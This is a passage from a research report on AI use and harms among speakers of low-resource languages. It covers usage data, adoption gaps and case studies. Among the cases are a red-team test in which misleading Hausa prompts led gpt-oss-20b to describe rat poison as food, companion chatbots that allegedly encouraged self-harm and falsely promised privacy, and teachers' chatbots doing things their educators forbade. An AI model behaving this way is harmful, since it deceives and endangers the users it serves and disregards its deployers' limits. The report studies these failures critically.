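| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils accepted good prompts about as often as the others did, so the training did not simply make them more suspicious. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Pupils without training tended to get lower scores when they replaced a good prompt with one of their own, which suggests that doubting a prompt is of limited use to people who don't know how to improve it.

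The evidence for the workshop is still weak. The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The improvement in scores was small, and nobody checked whether the new habits lasted beyond two days. The pupils could use the chatbot throughout, so the results do not show that they learned more science.

Training can also help people decide when not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images in a randomized trial. The analysis covered 592 Australian adults without a university education, a group that many studies of AI literacy neglect. Both formats reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions without affecting their intention to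 ask lower-risk ones. This selective caution is more useful than general distrust, provided that people can get help elsewhere. However, the trial measured only what people said they would do, and they may still ask higher-risk questions when, for example, their child is sick and there is no doctor nearby.

### Interfaces that encourage checking

An interface can encourage people to think each time they use it, without a separate course. One idea is a chatbot that guides users through checking a claim. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, who judged real photographs, many with false captions. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no correction, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot asked questions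 about the picture, its source and the evidence before giving a verdict.

The conversation improved people's judgment slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.097). Links and written explanations did not significantly improve it, but all three methods made people a little less willing to share false claims.

A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone. Without help, the scores of people who had used it had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to those of people who had received no correction, a decline just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). In India, the decline was about as large for claims people had not discussed with the chatbot as for those they had, so they had apparently not learned a method they could apply on their own.

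Jaidka and colleagues conclude that an engaging conversation is no substitute for AI literacy acquired slowly. That is plausible, but their study did not measure AI literacy or compare the chatbot with a course. It was also conducted in 2024 and early 2025, with an older model following a fixed script. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found a similar pattern over four weeks. People were more accurate while they could consult the AI, but their accuracy without it declined.

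Temporary help may be enough for a health app, because the app would prompt people to check answers every time they used it. The loss matters more if people switch to another assistant or go offline and have to judge information alone.

Another option is to give users feedback about their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback made people hand less of their thinking over to AI assistants but did not make them better at judging their own ability. The 704 participants were divided among five conditions, including one without AI, and predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average they underestimated their scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, with no significant difference between the conditions. Using AI therefore does not always lead to overconfidence, although participants in the law school experiment had overestimated their scores.

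Users also need information they can interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what an MMLU accuracy of 85% would mean to an ordinary person and recommends simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. The developer of a Yoruba app, for example, could state that about one in four test answers was wrong and list the kinds of questions with the most errors. The developer would then need to test whether users rejected more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

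## Usage records and surveys of who is reached

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and over half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English. Most people who use AI live in poorer countries, although people there are less likely to use it. Poor language support probably explains a small part of that difference. Failures can also harm a small group of users more than a much larger one.

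### The size and make-up of the audience

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. CTV News reported 900 million for late February, so the audience grew by about a third in seven months, if both figures cover the same products.

Most of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's users comes from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the leading languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share the most since July 2023. Burmese is also one of the five languages in which Shah and colleagues found small open models most likely to agree with users' dangerous ideas. ChatGPT may well be safer than those models, but its use in Burmese is growing faster than the public evidence on safety in that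 language.

The most detailed data on what people use language models for come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist. It covers 1.58 million messages from adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. By June 2025, 73% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Quartz reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who gave their age. Users with a college degree were more likely to use ChatGPT for work than those without one (46% versus 37%). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 has since risen in almost every country.

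Global averages can be misleading about a particular country. Worldwide, people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use, but in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali most users have typically masculine names. A company planning a maternal health assistant for Mali should therefore not expect ChatGPT's current users there to resemble the women it wants to reach.

### Use by country

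Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI from any company. Microsoft starts from anonymized records of activity on its software and adjusts them for the devices people use, internet access and population. The last row of the table comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition.

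| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between the two groups has hardly changed because use has grown at a similar relative rate in both. OpenAI describes the gap as closing, but it ranks countries by messages per person, and a country can rise in that ranking while falling further behind the leaders in absolute terms.

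The worldwide rate for the second quarter was 18.8%. The averages imply that about 80% of working-age people live in the Global South and that they make up more than two-thirds of all users. A developer that treats them as a secondary audience is therefore designing for a minority of users.

Differences between individual countries are larger. In the first quarter, the rate was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States.

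Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that these figures cover selected AI websites and apps but not AI features inside other software, so someone who only uses an assistant built into a messaging app would probably not be counted. The estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

### Whether language limits adoption

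The World Bank argues that AI models are often too inaccurate in local languages to be useful in places where information is hard to get. If so, people there would have less reason to use them. But many of these places are also poor and have limited internet access, which would reduce use even if the models worked perfectly in every language.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate these causes. They worked in three steps:

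1. They labeled each country by the amount of web text in its dominant language.
2. They gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled the low-resource group in income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure.
3. They estimated how many people in the low-resource group would use AI if language were not a disadvantage.

| Countries | Share of people using AI, 2025 |
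|---|---|
| Low-resource languages, observed | 10.0% |
| Low-resource languages, estimated without the disadvantage | 12.1% |
| Other countries, observed | 21.3% |

The observed difference is about 11 percentage points, of which 2.1 remain after the adjustment. Misra and colleagues describe the remaining difference as a shortfall of about 20%, since 2.1 is about a fifth of 10.0. This effect is meaningful, but income, infrastructure and age account for much more of the gap.

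The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave estimates of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and for two of them the interval just includes zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 countries.

Several other factors could account for part of the remaining 2.1 points:

- **Legal availability.** The researchers did not control for whether companies offer their products in a country. If they are absent from more of the low-resource group, the language effect will look too large. Restrictions in China, which counts as a high-resource country, would have the opposite effect.
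- **Education.** The study controls for income but not for literacy or digital skills. Microsoft puts digital skills at 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South.
- **Conflict.** Afghanistan and Myanmar are both in the low-resource group, and war may reduce use of AI there for reasons unrelated to language.
- **Country labels.** Benin counts as a high-resource country, although many people there speak Fongbe, which the models in an earlier experiment translated very badly. Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource, even though both countries have French as their official language. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.
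- **Missing data.** Our World in Data points out that Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data, including many in Sub-Saharan Africa. If the study included those values, some neighboring countries with different languages would have identical rates.

Another analysis of Microsoft's data suggests that language matters less to people who are already online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) looked at 15 countries with very low internet access. On average, 23% of their connected population used AI, compared with 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 12% of all working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. But where few people have internet access, those who do are likely to be richer and better educated than average. English is also an official language in both Zambia and Pakistan, so many of these users may not need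 a model that works in their first language.

Changes over time could provide better evidence. Microsoft attributes rapid growth in Japan and South Korea partly to models that handle Japanese and Korean better. South Korea's rate rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But over the same period, the models improved at almost everything, and new government policies took effect in Japan. Both countries are also rich and well connected, so their growth is weak evidence about Hausa speakers.

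A more convincing test would use the release of a new model that improved greatly in some languages and hardly at all in others. If use then grew faster among speakers of the languages that improved most, and the countries compared had the same products and similar earlier trends in use, language would be the most likely reason. Misra and colleagues found no clear change in the gap between 2024 and 2025, but one year is too short to show much.

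### Switching to English

Poor language support can also change how people use AI without stopping them from using it. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories and identified the language of each conversation.

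In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English generally exceeded the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was usually lower. African languages were almost absent. Languages were rarely used when models scored below about 65% on a translated exam. Above that, use tended to increase with the score. Models averaged 41% in the five African languages with results.

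The pattern suggests that many people switch to English when a model handles their own language badly, although Daepp and Slaughter stress that their study cannot establish the cause. People who know English may also be more likely to try a chatbot. Either way, a country can have a fair number of users even if the chatbot is almost useless to people who speak only Hausa.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, which probably removed many of the people who tried their own language, got a bad answer and never came back.

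### How audience size affects harm

The number of people a failure harms depends on four factors:

expected cases = users × uses per user × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

Even rare failures can be numerous when the audience is large. If each of 1.2 billion people asked one health question a week and 0.1% of the answers were dangerous, there would be 1.2 million dangerous answers a week. Most would do no harm, because people would ignore them, check them or ask a doctor. The amount of harm therefore depends heavily on how often people do these things, which varies between groups.

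In this invented example, both groups use the same assistant. The Hausa speakers ask more questions because they have fewer doctors to turn to. For the same reason, a bad answer is more likely to lead to harm.

| | English speakers | Hausa speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 2 million |
| Health questions per user per week | 1 | 3 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 15% |
| Bad answers per week | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
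| Chance that a bad answer causes harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cases of harm per week | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The Hausa speakers make up about 2% of users but suffer 90% of the harm. Halving the failure rate in Hausa would prevent 4,500 cases a week, compared with 1,000 from eliminating every failure in English. A developer that tracked only the overall failure rate of 1.8% could easily decide to work on English first.

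The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A failure rate of 15% is lower than the 25% of Hausa answers from small models that Gabriel and colleagues judged harmful, but a strong model would probably fail much less often. If a bad answer had the same 0.1% chance of causing harm in both groups, there would be 900 cases among the Hausa speakers and 1,000 among the English speakers. Developers can measure the first three factors from their records and tests. Measuring the fourth requires tracking what people do after they read an answer, as the trial at two Nigerian clinics did with prescribing.

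### Teachers' chatbots in real use

Many people use a model through a product that someone else has configured, often in education. In Daepp and Slaughter's data, schooling was the main purpose of most users in two-thirds of countries, and its share tended to be higher where incomes were lower (a correlation of −0.64).

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected chatbots that 85 college educators built during an online course by writing instructions in ordinary language. The researchers analyzed 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, mostly students. A language model compared each conversation with the educator's instructions and looked for 29 kinds of failure. These six were the most common.

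| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the educator required | 53.8% |
| Did not explain at the start what it could help with | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% |
| Did something the educator had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

A test of factual accuracy would have missed most of these problems. One forbidden action, for example, could be writing an essay for a student. The second failure is about scope, since students who don't know what a chatbot is for can't tell when a request falls outside its purpose.

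Five popular chatbots supplied 56% of the conversations, so the percentages mainly describe those chatbots. The automated judge agreed well with the researchers, but they checked it on only 45 conversations.

Liu and colleagues then added standard instructions that made ten of the chatbots introduce themselves, keep a list of the educator's requirements and ask for one thing at a time. In a trial with 200 paid college students, the average number of these six failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and the rate of giving away full answers too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

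The students were role-playing rather than doing their own coursework, and nobody measured what they learned. Still, the educators did not have to understand machine learning or rewrite their instructions to get the improvement. A company that hosts such chatbots could add similar instructions to all of them.

### How Claude's values vary by language

People who ask the same thing in different languages may also get different kinds of advice. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyzed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

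A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarized them as four axes. They adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that replies in one language would not seem warmer just because its speakers asked for more personal advice.

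| Axis | Languages near one end | Languages near the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi and Arabic (warmth) | English and Russian (rigor) |
| Deference or caution | Arabic (deference) | English (caution) |
| Depth or brevity | English (depth) | Arabic (brevity) |
| Candor or execution | Dutch (candor) | Indonesian (execution) |

Warmth here includes praising a person's ideas, and rigor includes correcting details and asking for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of how good it is.

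Some of this variation may be desirable, since languages differ in what counts as polite. Anthropic does not know how much of it users want, or which features of the training data cause it. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. If that also holds in Hindi, Hindi speakers may need more help to notice mistakes than English speakers do.

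The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, belongs to the family under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labels. If Sonnet detects politeness more readily in some languages than in others, part of the difference between languages could come from the labeling. The study did not examine whether the advice was correct or what users did with it.

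### People missing from the records

Usage records cover only people who send messages, so they omit anyone without electricity, a phone or an affordable connection. Someone who gives up after one bad reply in Hausa soon drops out of the count of active users. In the EduWild data, 28% of users' conversations ended after a single exchange. Presumably some of those people had found what they needed and others had lost patience, but it is impossible to tell them apart from this figure alone.

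Usage records also count accounts rather than people. If three family members share a phone, they may appear as one user with a confusing mix of ages and interests. When a health worker consults an assistant on behalf of patients, the patients do not appear in the records.

Usage records can also understate demand for a language. OpenAI classifies each user by the language they write in most often, so a Hausa speaker who has learned to write in English counts as an English user. A developer who sees few Hausa messages could then conclude that few people want to use Hausa, and put even less work into supporting it.

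*Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding product, and its age breakdown covers only people who stated their age. OpenAI's adoption figures also exclude users under 18 and countries where it does not operate. Use of downloaded models usually leaves no such records.

Household surveys can fill many of the gaps in usage records, because interviewers can ask people who have never used AI why they haven't. A useful survey would ask which languages people tried, whether they stopped, and whether anyone else uses AI on their behalf. It would have to be conducted in local languages and partly in person, since an online survey in English would miss the same people the records miss.

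### A goal of reaching 3.4 billion people

In 2026, a coalition of about 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and the African research network Masakhane, set a five-year goal. According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, they aim for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to "be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". The partners plan to build open language datasets, benchmarks and applications. They acknowledge that people will also need electricity, connectivity and cheap devices.

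The statement does not explain the number or name the languages it is based on. If they include Indonesian, which already has a strong web presence, the coalition could make rapid progress by improving support for Indonesian alone, with no change for thousands of smaller languages.

"Able to use" is also open to interpretation. On the weakest reading, a person is reached once a model attempts to answer in their language, which most models already do for nearly all languages. The coalition sets a higher standard and wants AI to work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them".

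The coalition could turn that standard into a measurable target. For each language, it could define common tasks, such as understanding a clinic's instructions, and set minimum scores for accuracy and safety in both text and speech. To calculate how many people are reached, it would multiply the number of speakers of each language that passes by the share who have a device and an affordable connection, then add the results. People who speak several of the languages should count only once. If 40% of the 77 million Hausa speakers had such access, passing the test in Hausa would add about 31 million people.

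This would still measure opportunity rather than use. To check whether people benefit, the coalition could commission household surveys that ask respondents to complete one of the tasks with an AI tool in their own language. It should publish the results by language, with separate figures for women, rural residents and people who cannot read. The first survey would have to take place soon. Some of the 3.4 billion people can already use AI in their own language, and without a starting figure the coalition could count them as people it had reached.

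## Documented harms outside the designed use

Usage records rarely show what happened after someone acted on an answer. Case reports can, but their evidence varies in strength. One of the six cases below is a researcher's test that harmed nobody, while another rests on hundreds of court decisions. Three involve translation software or speech recognition instead of chatbots, but these tools also generate fluent text that can be wrong without any visible sign.

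### Rat poison as food in Hausa

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model that runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives exam results in English and 14 other languages, not including Hausa. The lowest score was 50.1%, in Yoruba, compared with 85.3% in English. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, but does not intend these models for diagnosis or treatment. That exclusion does not clearly cover questions about whether something is safe to eat.

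*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) describes tests in Hausa, run through a public website as part of a competition to find the model's flaws. The prompts typically began with neutral requests and gradually introduced misleading assumptions, and some included thanks for the model's answers.

Two of the prompts asked about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison whose name means "rat's rice". The model identified the insecticide as moringa leaves and the poison as a locust, and began listing the contents of 100 grams of it. It also explained when to plant spaghetti. Inuwa-Dutse blames insufficient safety training in Hausa, but these answers suggest that the model had not learned what the words mean, in which case training it to refuse dangerous requests would not help much.

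The harm appeared only in a test. In a survey of 61 people, 98% recognized the two products as toxic, so most Hausa speakers would probably reject this advice, but similar advice about a less familiar chemical could be more dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues later described the examples as coming from a model "deployed in Hausa", which makes them sound like failures in everyday use.

OpenAI could have found the problem before release by having Hausa speakers test the model with questions about common household products. Anyone who builds a Hausa app on the model should do the same.

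### A pronoun in an asylum claim

The declared scope in this case is unknown because nobody has publicly identified the software. *Incident 532* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists the developer as unknown.

Boing Boing (2023), quoting an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that a US court rejected a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee's asylum claim because the written application did not match the interviews. A translation tool had allegedly replaced "I" with "we" in the written statement, which made the refugee appear to have changed the story.

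The accounts differ on important details. The AI Incident Database attributes the denial to a government agency instead of a court. A translator interviewed by PBS described the same pronoun error in a Dari translation, which may be a separate case or another account of the same case.

Much of the evidence comes from translators with a stake in the matter. *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, an article on the news site Context, reports one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The founder of Respond Crisis Translation, the network of human translators he belongs to, relayed the estimate. People may have sought his help because something had already gone wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about asylum claims in general.

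Errors also occur in languages with plenty of training text. Futurism reports that an applicant used the Spanish "mi jefe" to mean her father, and an app translated it as "my boss". The authorities denied her claim too.

The harm in these cases could be severe, but the translation's role in it is still only alleged. Immigration authorities had the best chance to prevent it, because they could have asked a human translator to check the original statement before treating a discrepancy as a sign of dishonesty. An applicant who cannot read English is unlikely to notice a wrong pronoun.

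### Invented text in medical notes

OpenAI advised against using Whisper, its speech recognition model, in "high-risk domains" or for decisions in which errors could have serious consequences, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. OpenAI told The Verge (2024) that its policies prohibited certain high-stakes uses through its API, but that it only recommended against them in the model card for the downloadable version.

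The company Nabla built a tool on Whisper that turns medical consultations into notes. About 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using it by late 2024, as IT Brew (2024) reported from an Associated Press investigation. Slator's *OpenAI’s Transcription Tool Whisper Faces Bad Press for Healthcare Hallucinations* reports that the tool had been used for about seven million medical visits.

Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. Fortune (2024) reports that these have included racial commentary, violent language and imaginary medical treatments. Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things* reports that one researcher found invented text in 80% of the Whisper transcripts he inspected. *Psychotic Whisper*, a linguist's post on Language Log, discusses whether background noise triggers the inventions, which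 would make poor recordings riskier.

The 80% figure counts every transcript with at least some invented text, but does not show how many errors remain in a medical note after a doctor has read it. These reports establish that Whisper invents text and that many clinicians used a product based on it, but not that invented text injured a patient.

Nabla and the hospitals were in the best position to reduce the risk because they chose to use Whisper in medicine. They could keep the recording until the doctor has checked the note against it. A doctor who sees only Nabla's product may never learn about OpenAI's warning, and the patient is even less likely to know about it.

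### Machine translation on small Wikipedias

Wikipedia volunteers can paste in text from any translation tool, so no single declared scope covers the translations there. Many have pasted in machine translations in languages with few active editors. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated in 2025 that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contain such translations.

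The software translates badly, and the people who publish the results often don't correct the errors. This can happen even on English Wikipedia, where 404 Media reports that translations from a project called OKA included swapped sources and unexplained additions. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. English Wikipedia has many editors who can find such errors, but a small edition may have almost none.

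The damage to the articles is well supported, although the percentages are estimates. The "doom spiral" is more speculative. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so bad articles could make the next model worse, and volunteers could then use that model to produce more bad articles. This is a serious concern for Hausa because its Wikipedia is small, but the estimates do not measure how much worse any model has become.

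Volunteers could prevent most of the damage by not publishing in languages they cannot read. Wikipedia's communities could also hold back long machine translations until a fluent speaker has checked them, and developers could leave unchecked articles out of their training text.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, had a 12+ rating in app stores until July 2024, according to PPC Land. Its declared audience therefore included the teenagers in the best-known cases. The company offered the app as entertainment, but the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a founder as saying in 2023 that it would help people who are "lonely or depressed".

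Users entered their own birth dates, and the complaint says that the company did not verify the dates until late 2025. Two of these users, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots on the app. Their families allege that the chatbots had sexual conversations with them and responded dangerously or inadequately when they expressed suicidal thoughts. Kentucky's complaint cites a television report that Peralta mentioned suicide 55 times and the app did not alert her parents.

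The deaths are established, but no court has decided whether the chatbots caused them. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, argued that the companies were liable for harm from minors' "foreseeable use" (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case formally ended in October. OpenAI faces similar lawsuits and has denied that its products were responsible for the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, according to Fortune (2026).

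Newly public parts of Kentucky's complaint describe conversations from 2025 in which Character.ai chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behavior. But Character.ai had added safeguards by then, so this is weak evidence about what the chatbots did in 2025.

Character.AI had the most control over the risk. In October 2025, more than three years after launch, it announced that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. Kentucky alleges that users can still get around the restriction by entering a false birth date. The company could also have stopped characters from posing as professionals. Jones reports that when consumer groups tested the app, a "therapist" promised that their conversations would stay private, but the company uses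 conversations to train its models. Parents could do less, partly because many did not know that such apps existed.

### Invented citations in court

Courts rarely identify the AI product behind an invented citation, so the product's declared scope is usually unknown. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with such material. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a version from late January 2026, only two named a product, ChatGPT in both cases.

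In 30 of the 50 decisions, the person using AI had no lawyer. Another 18 decisions involved lawyers, one involved a prosecutor, and one involved a judge. Law360 Canada found a similar pattern in 111 Canadian decisions, 78% of which involved people representing themselves. Professionals make the same mistake, and a 2025 list by Stanford CIS includes 114 American cases involving lawyers.

A model can generate a correctly formatted case name, date and court for a case that does not exist. People who treat the model as a search engine may not realize this, but not everyone can credibly claim ignorance. One man told a judge that he had read the cases he cited, and the judge doubted it. Specialized legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false information at rates of 17% to 33% in a study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

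The harm is better established here than in the other cases because judges examined the filings. Many litigants received only a warning, but one had to pay $500, and in another case the court recommended dismissing the lawsuit permanently. Some litigants had weak cases and might have lost anyway. Opposing parties also spend time looking for cited decisions that do not exist.

The person filing a document can usually keep fabricated citations out of it by looking up each one. Courts could help by using software that checks citations automatically, the subject of *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson). Developers could make checking easier by linking each citation to the decision and flagging any citation for which they find no decision.

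### How the causes combine

In most of these cases, better performance in one language would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

| Case | Language | User group | Misunderstanding of the technology | Deployer's choices | Status of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa food advice | Main cause | Not a factor | Not tested | Not a factor | Shown in a test |
| Asylum claim | Probable cause | Applicants could not check the English | Officials may have trusted the translation | Nobody checked the translation | Alleged |
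| Medical notes | No evidence | Patients did not choose the tool | Doctors may not have expected invented text | Main cause | Errors shown, injury not established |
| Small Wikipedias | Main cause | Few fluent editors | Some volunteers trusted the output | Not enough review | Bad articles established, wider damage uncertain |
| Companion chatbots | No evidence | Main factor | Some children may have believed the characters | Weak age checks and safeguards, allegedly | Deaths established, causation alleged |
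| Court filings | No evidence | Many people had no lawyer | Main cause, though some users were careless | Varies by product | Established by courts |

The companion chatbot case also differs because the teenagers were part of the declared audience. A narrower age rating might have protected some of them, but only if the company had enforced it.

### What case reports cannot measure

Case reports cannot provide a failure rate, because they rarely include the occasions when nothing went wrong. Even with seven million medical visits, nobody can calculate the risk per visit without knowing how many notes contained a serious error.

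Charlotin's database grew from 979 cases in late January 2026 to 2,184 in October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), but the increase is hard to interpret. People may have used AI for more filings, become more careless or been caught more often. The count also omits invented citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

Heavy attention can make some harms look more common than they are. Several outlets reported the asylum case, and a reader could easily mistake their accounts for separate incidents. The same can happen with lawsuits. Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

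The evidence also lacks a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. A doctor who writes notes by hand also forgets things, and an asylum seeker without machine translation might get a good human translator, a bad one or none at all. Rest of World describes errors in Pashto and Dari as common in both human and machine translation.

Researchers can sometimes make this comparison when a change affects some groups before others. Zhu and Walker (2026) used such a natural experiment in *The AI Democratization Paradox* to study machine translation in more than 100 Wikipedia language communities. Similar studies of clinics or courts would be more useful than further lists of failures.

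### Why incidents in small languages go unreported

A harm enters a database only if someone connects it to the model's answer and reports it publicly, and the database's maintainers notice the report. Each step is harder in a small language. The table continues the invented example of weekly harm from bad health advice, with reporting rates that are also invented.

| | English speakers | Hausa speakers |
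|---|---|---|
| Cases of harm per week | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Share that someone connects to the answer | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those that someone reports publicly | 10% | 2% |
| Share of reports that enter a database | 50% | 10% |
| Recorded cases per week | 10 | About 1 |

The database would contain about ten times as many incidents in English, even though nine times as many people were harmed in Hausa.

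Real databases show signs of this bias. In Charlotin's October count, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) are American decisions, while more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in languages other than English. The difference may partly reflect how often Americans go to court, but court decisions in English are also easier to find when compiling an international database.

Most of the known cases in smaller languages were found because someone looked for them. Inuwa-Dutse entered a competition, translators reviewed rejected asylum claims and a magazine audited Inuktitut pages. If a farmer follows bad advice about a pesticide, there may be nobody to investigate. A lack of reported harm in a language is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe in it.

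Developers could collect better evidence if they let people report bad answers by voice and in their own language. They could also pay local clinics or legal aid groups to review a random sample of answers, with users' consent, instead of waiting for complaints.

### Benefits of good-faith use

Using a model for something its developer did not plan or test can also help people. The good results with health workers' questions in Rwanda come from a test, but they show that a ban on all medical use could deprive people of good advice.

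Small languages can also benefit. A staff member at the National Library of Wales used a GPT model to write summaries in Welsh, then proofread each one. The summaries had very few factual errors and no signs of invented information. Most corrections were to language mistakes, such as translating "silent films" as "quiet films". Because the same mistakes recurred across articles, the staff member could correct many of them in bulk.

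Wikipedia's translation tool has also been useful to people who can check its output. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* event page, translation students had used it for eight years to gain experience and publish their work. These students had the language skills that many contributors to the smallest Wikipedia editions lack.

Incident databases leave out successes. If someone without a lawyer drafts a claim with ChatGPT, checks every citation and wins, the case will not appear in Charlotin's database. To compare benefits with harms, researchers would have to follow a group of users from the start, including those for whom nothing went wrong.

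## Licenses, laws and access checks

Character.AI's age limit did little to protect the teenagers who used the app, because the company allegedly went years without checking users' birth dates. A statement about who a model is for becomes an effective rule only if someone can check whether people follow it and act when they don't. The table compares the main kinds of rule.

| Rule | Who checks | What they can detect | After a breach |
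|---|---|---|---|
| License for a downloaded model | Often nobody | Public products, but not private use | Loss of the license, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Terms of service | The company that runs the model | Messages and account activity | Blocked answers or a closed account |
| Country limit | The company | Internet address, phone number, payment card | Blocked access or a closed account |
| Ownership limit | The company | Business records and what the customer discloses | A closed account |
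| Age limit | The company, often with a verification firm | Birth date, patterns of use, selfie or ID | A restricted version or no access |
| Access tier | The company, sometimes with a government | Who the customer is and what it sends | Loss of special access |

### Use restrictions in licenses

A license can forbid a use that a model card can only advise against. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use, change and share the model but prohibits a list of uses. Pistilli and colleagues trace such licenses to developers' concern about misuse and see them as working alongside model cards.

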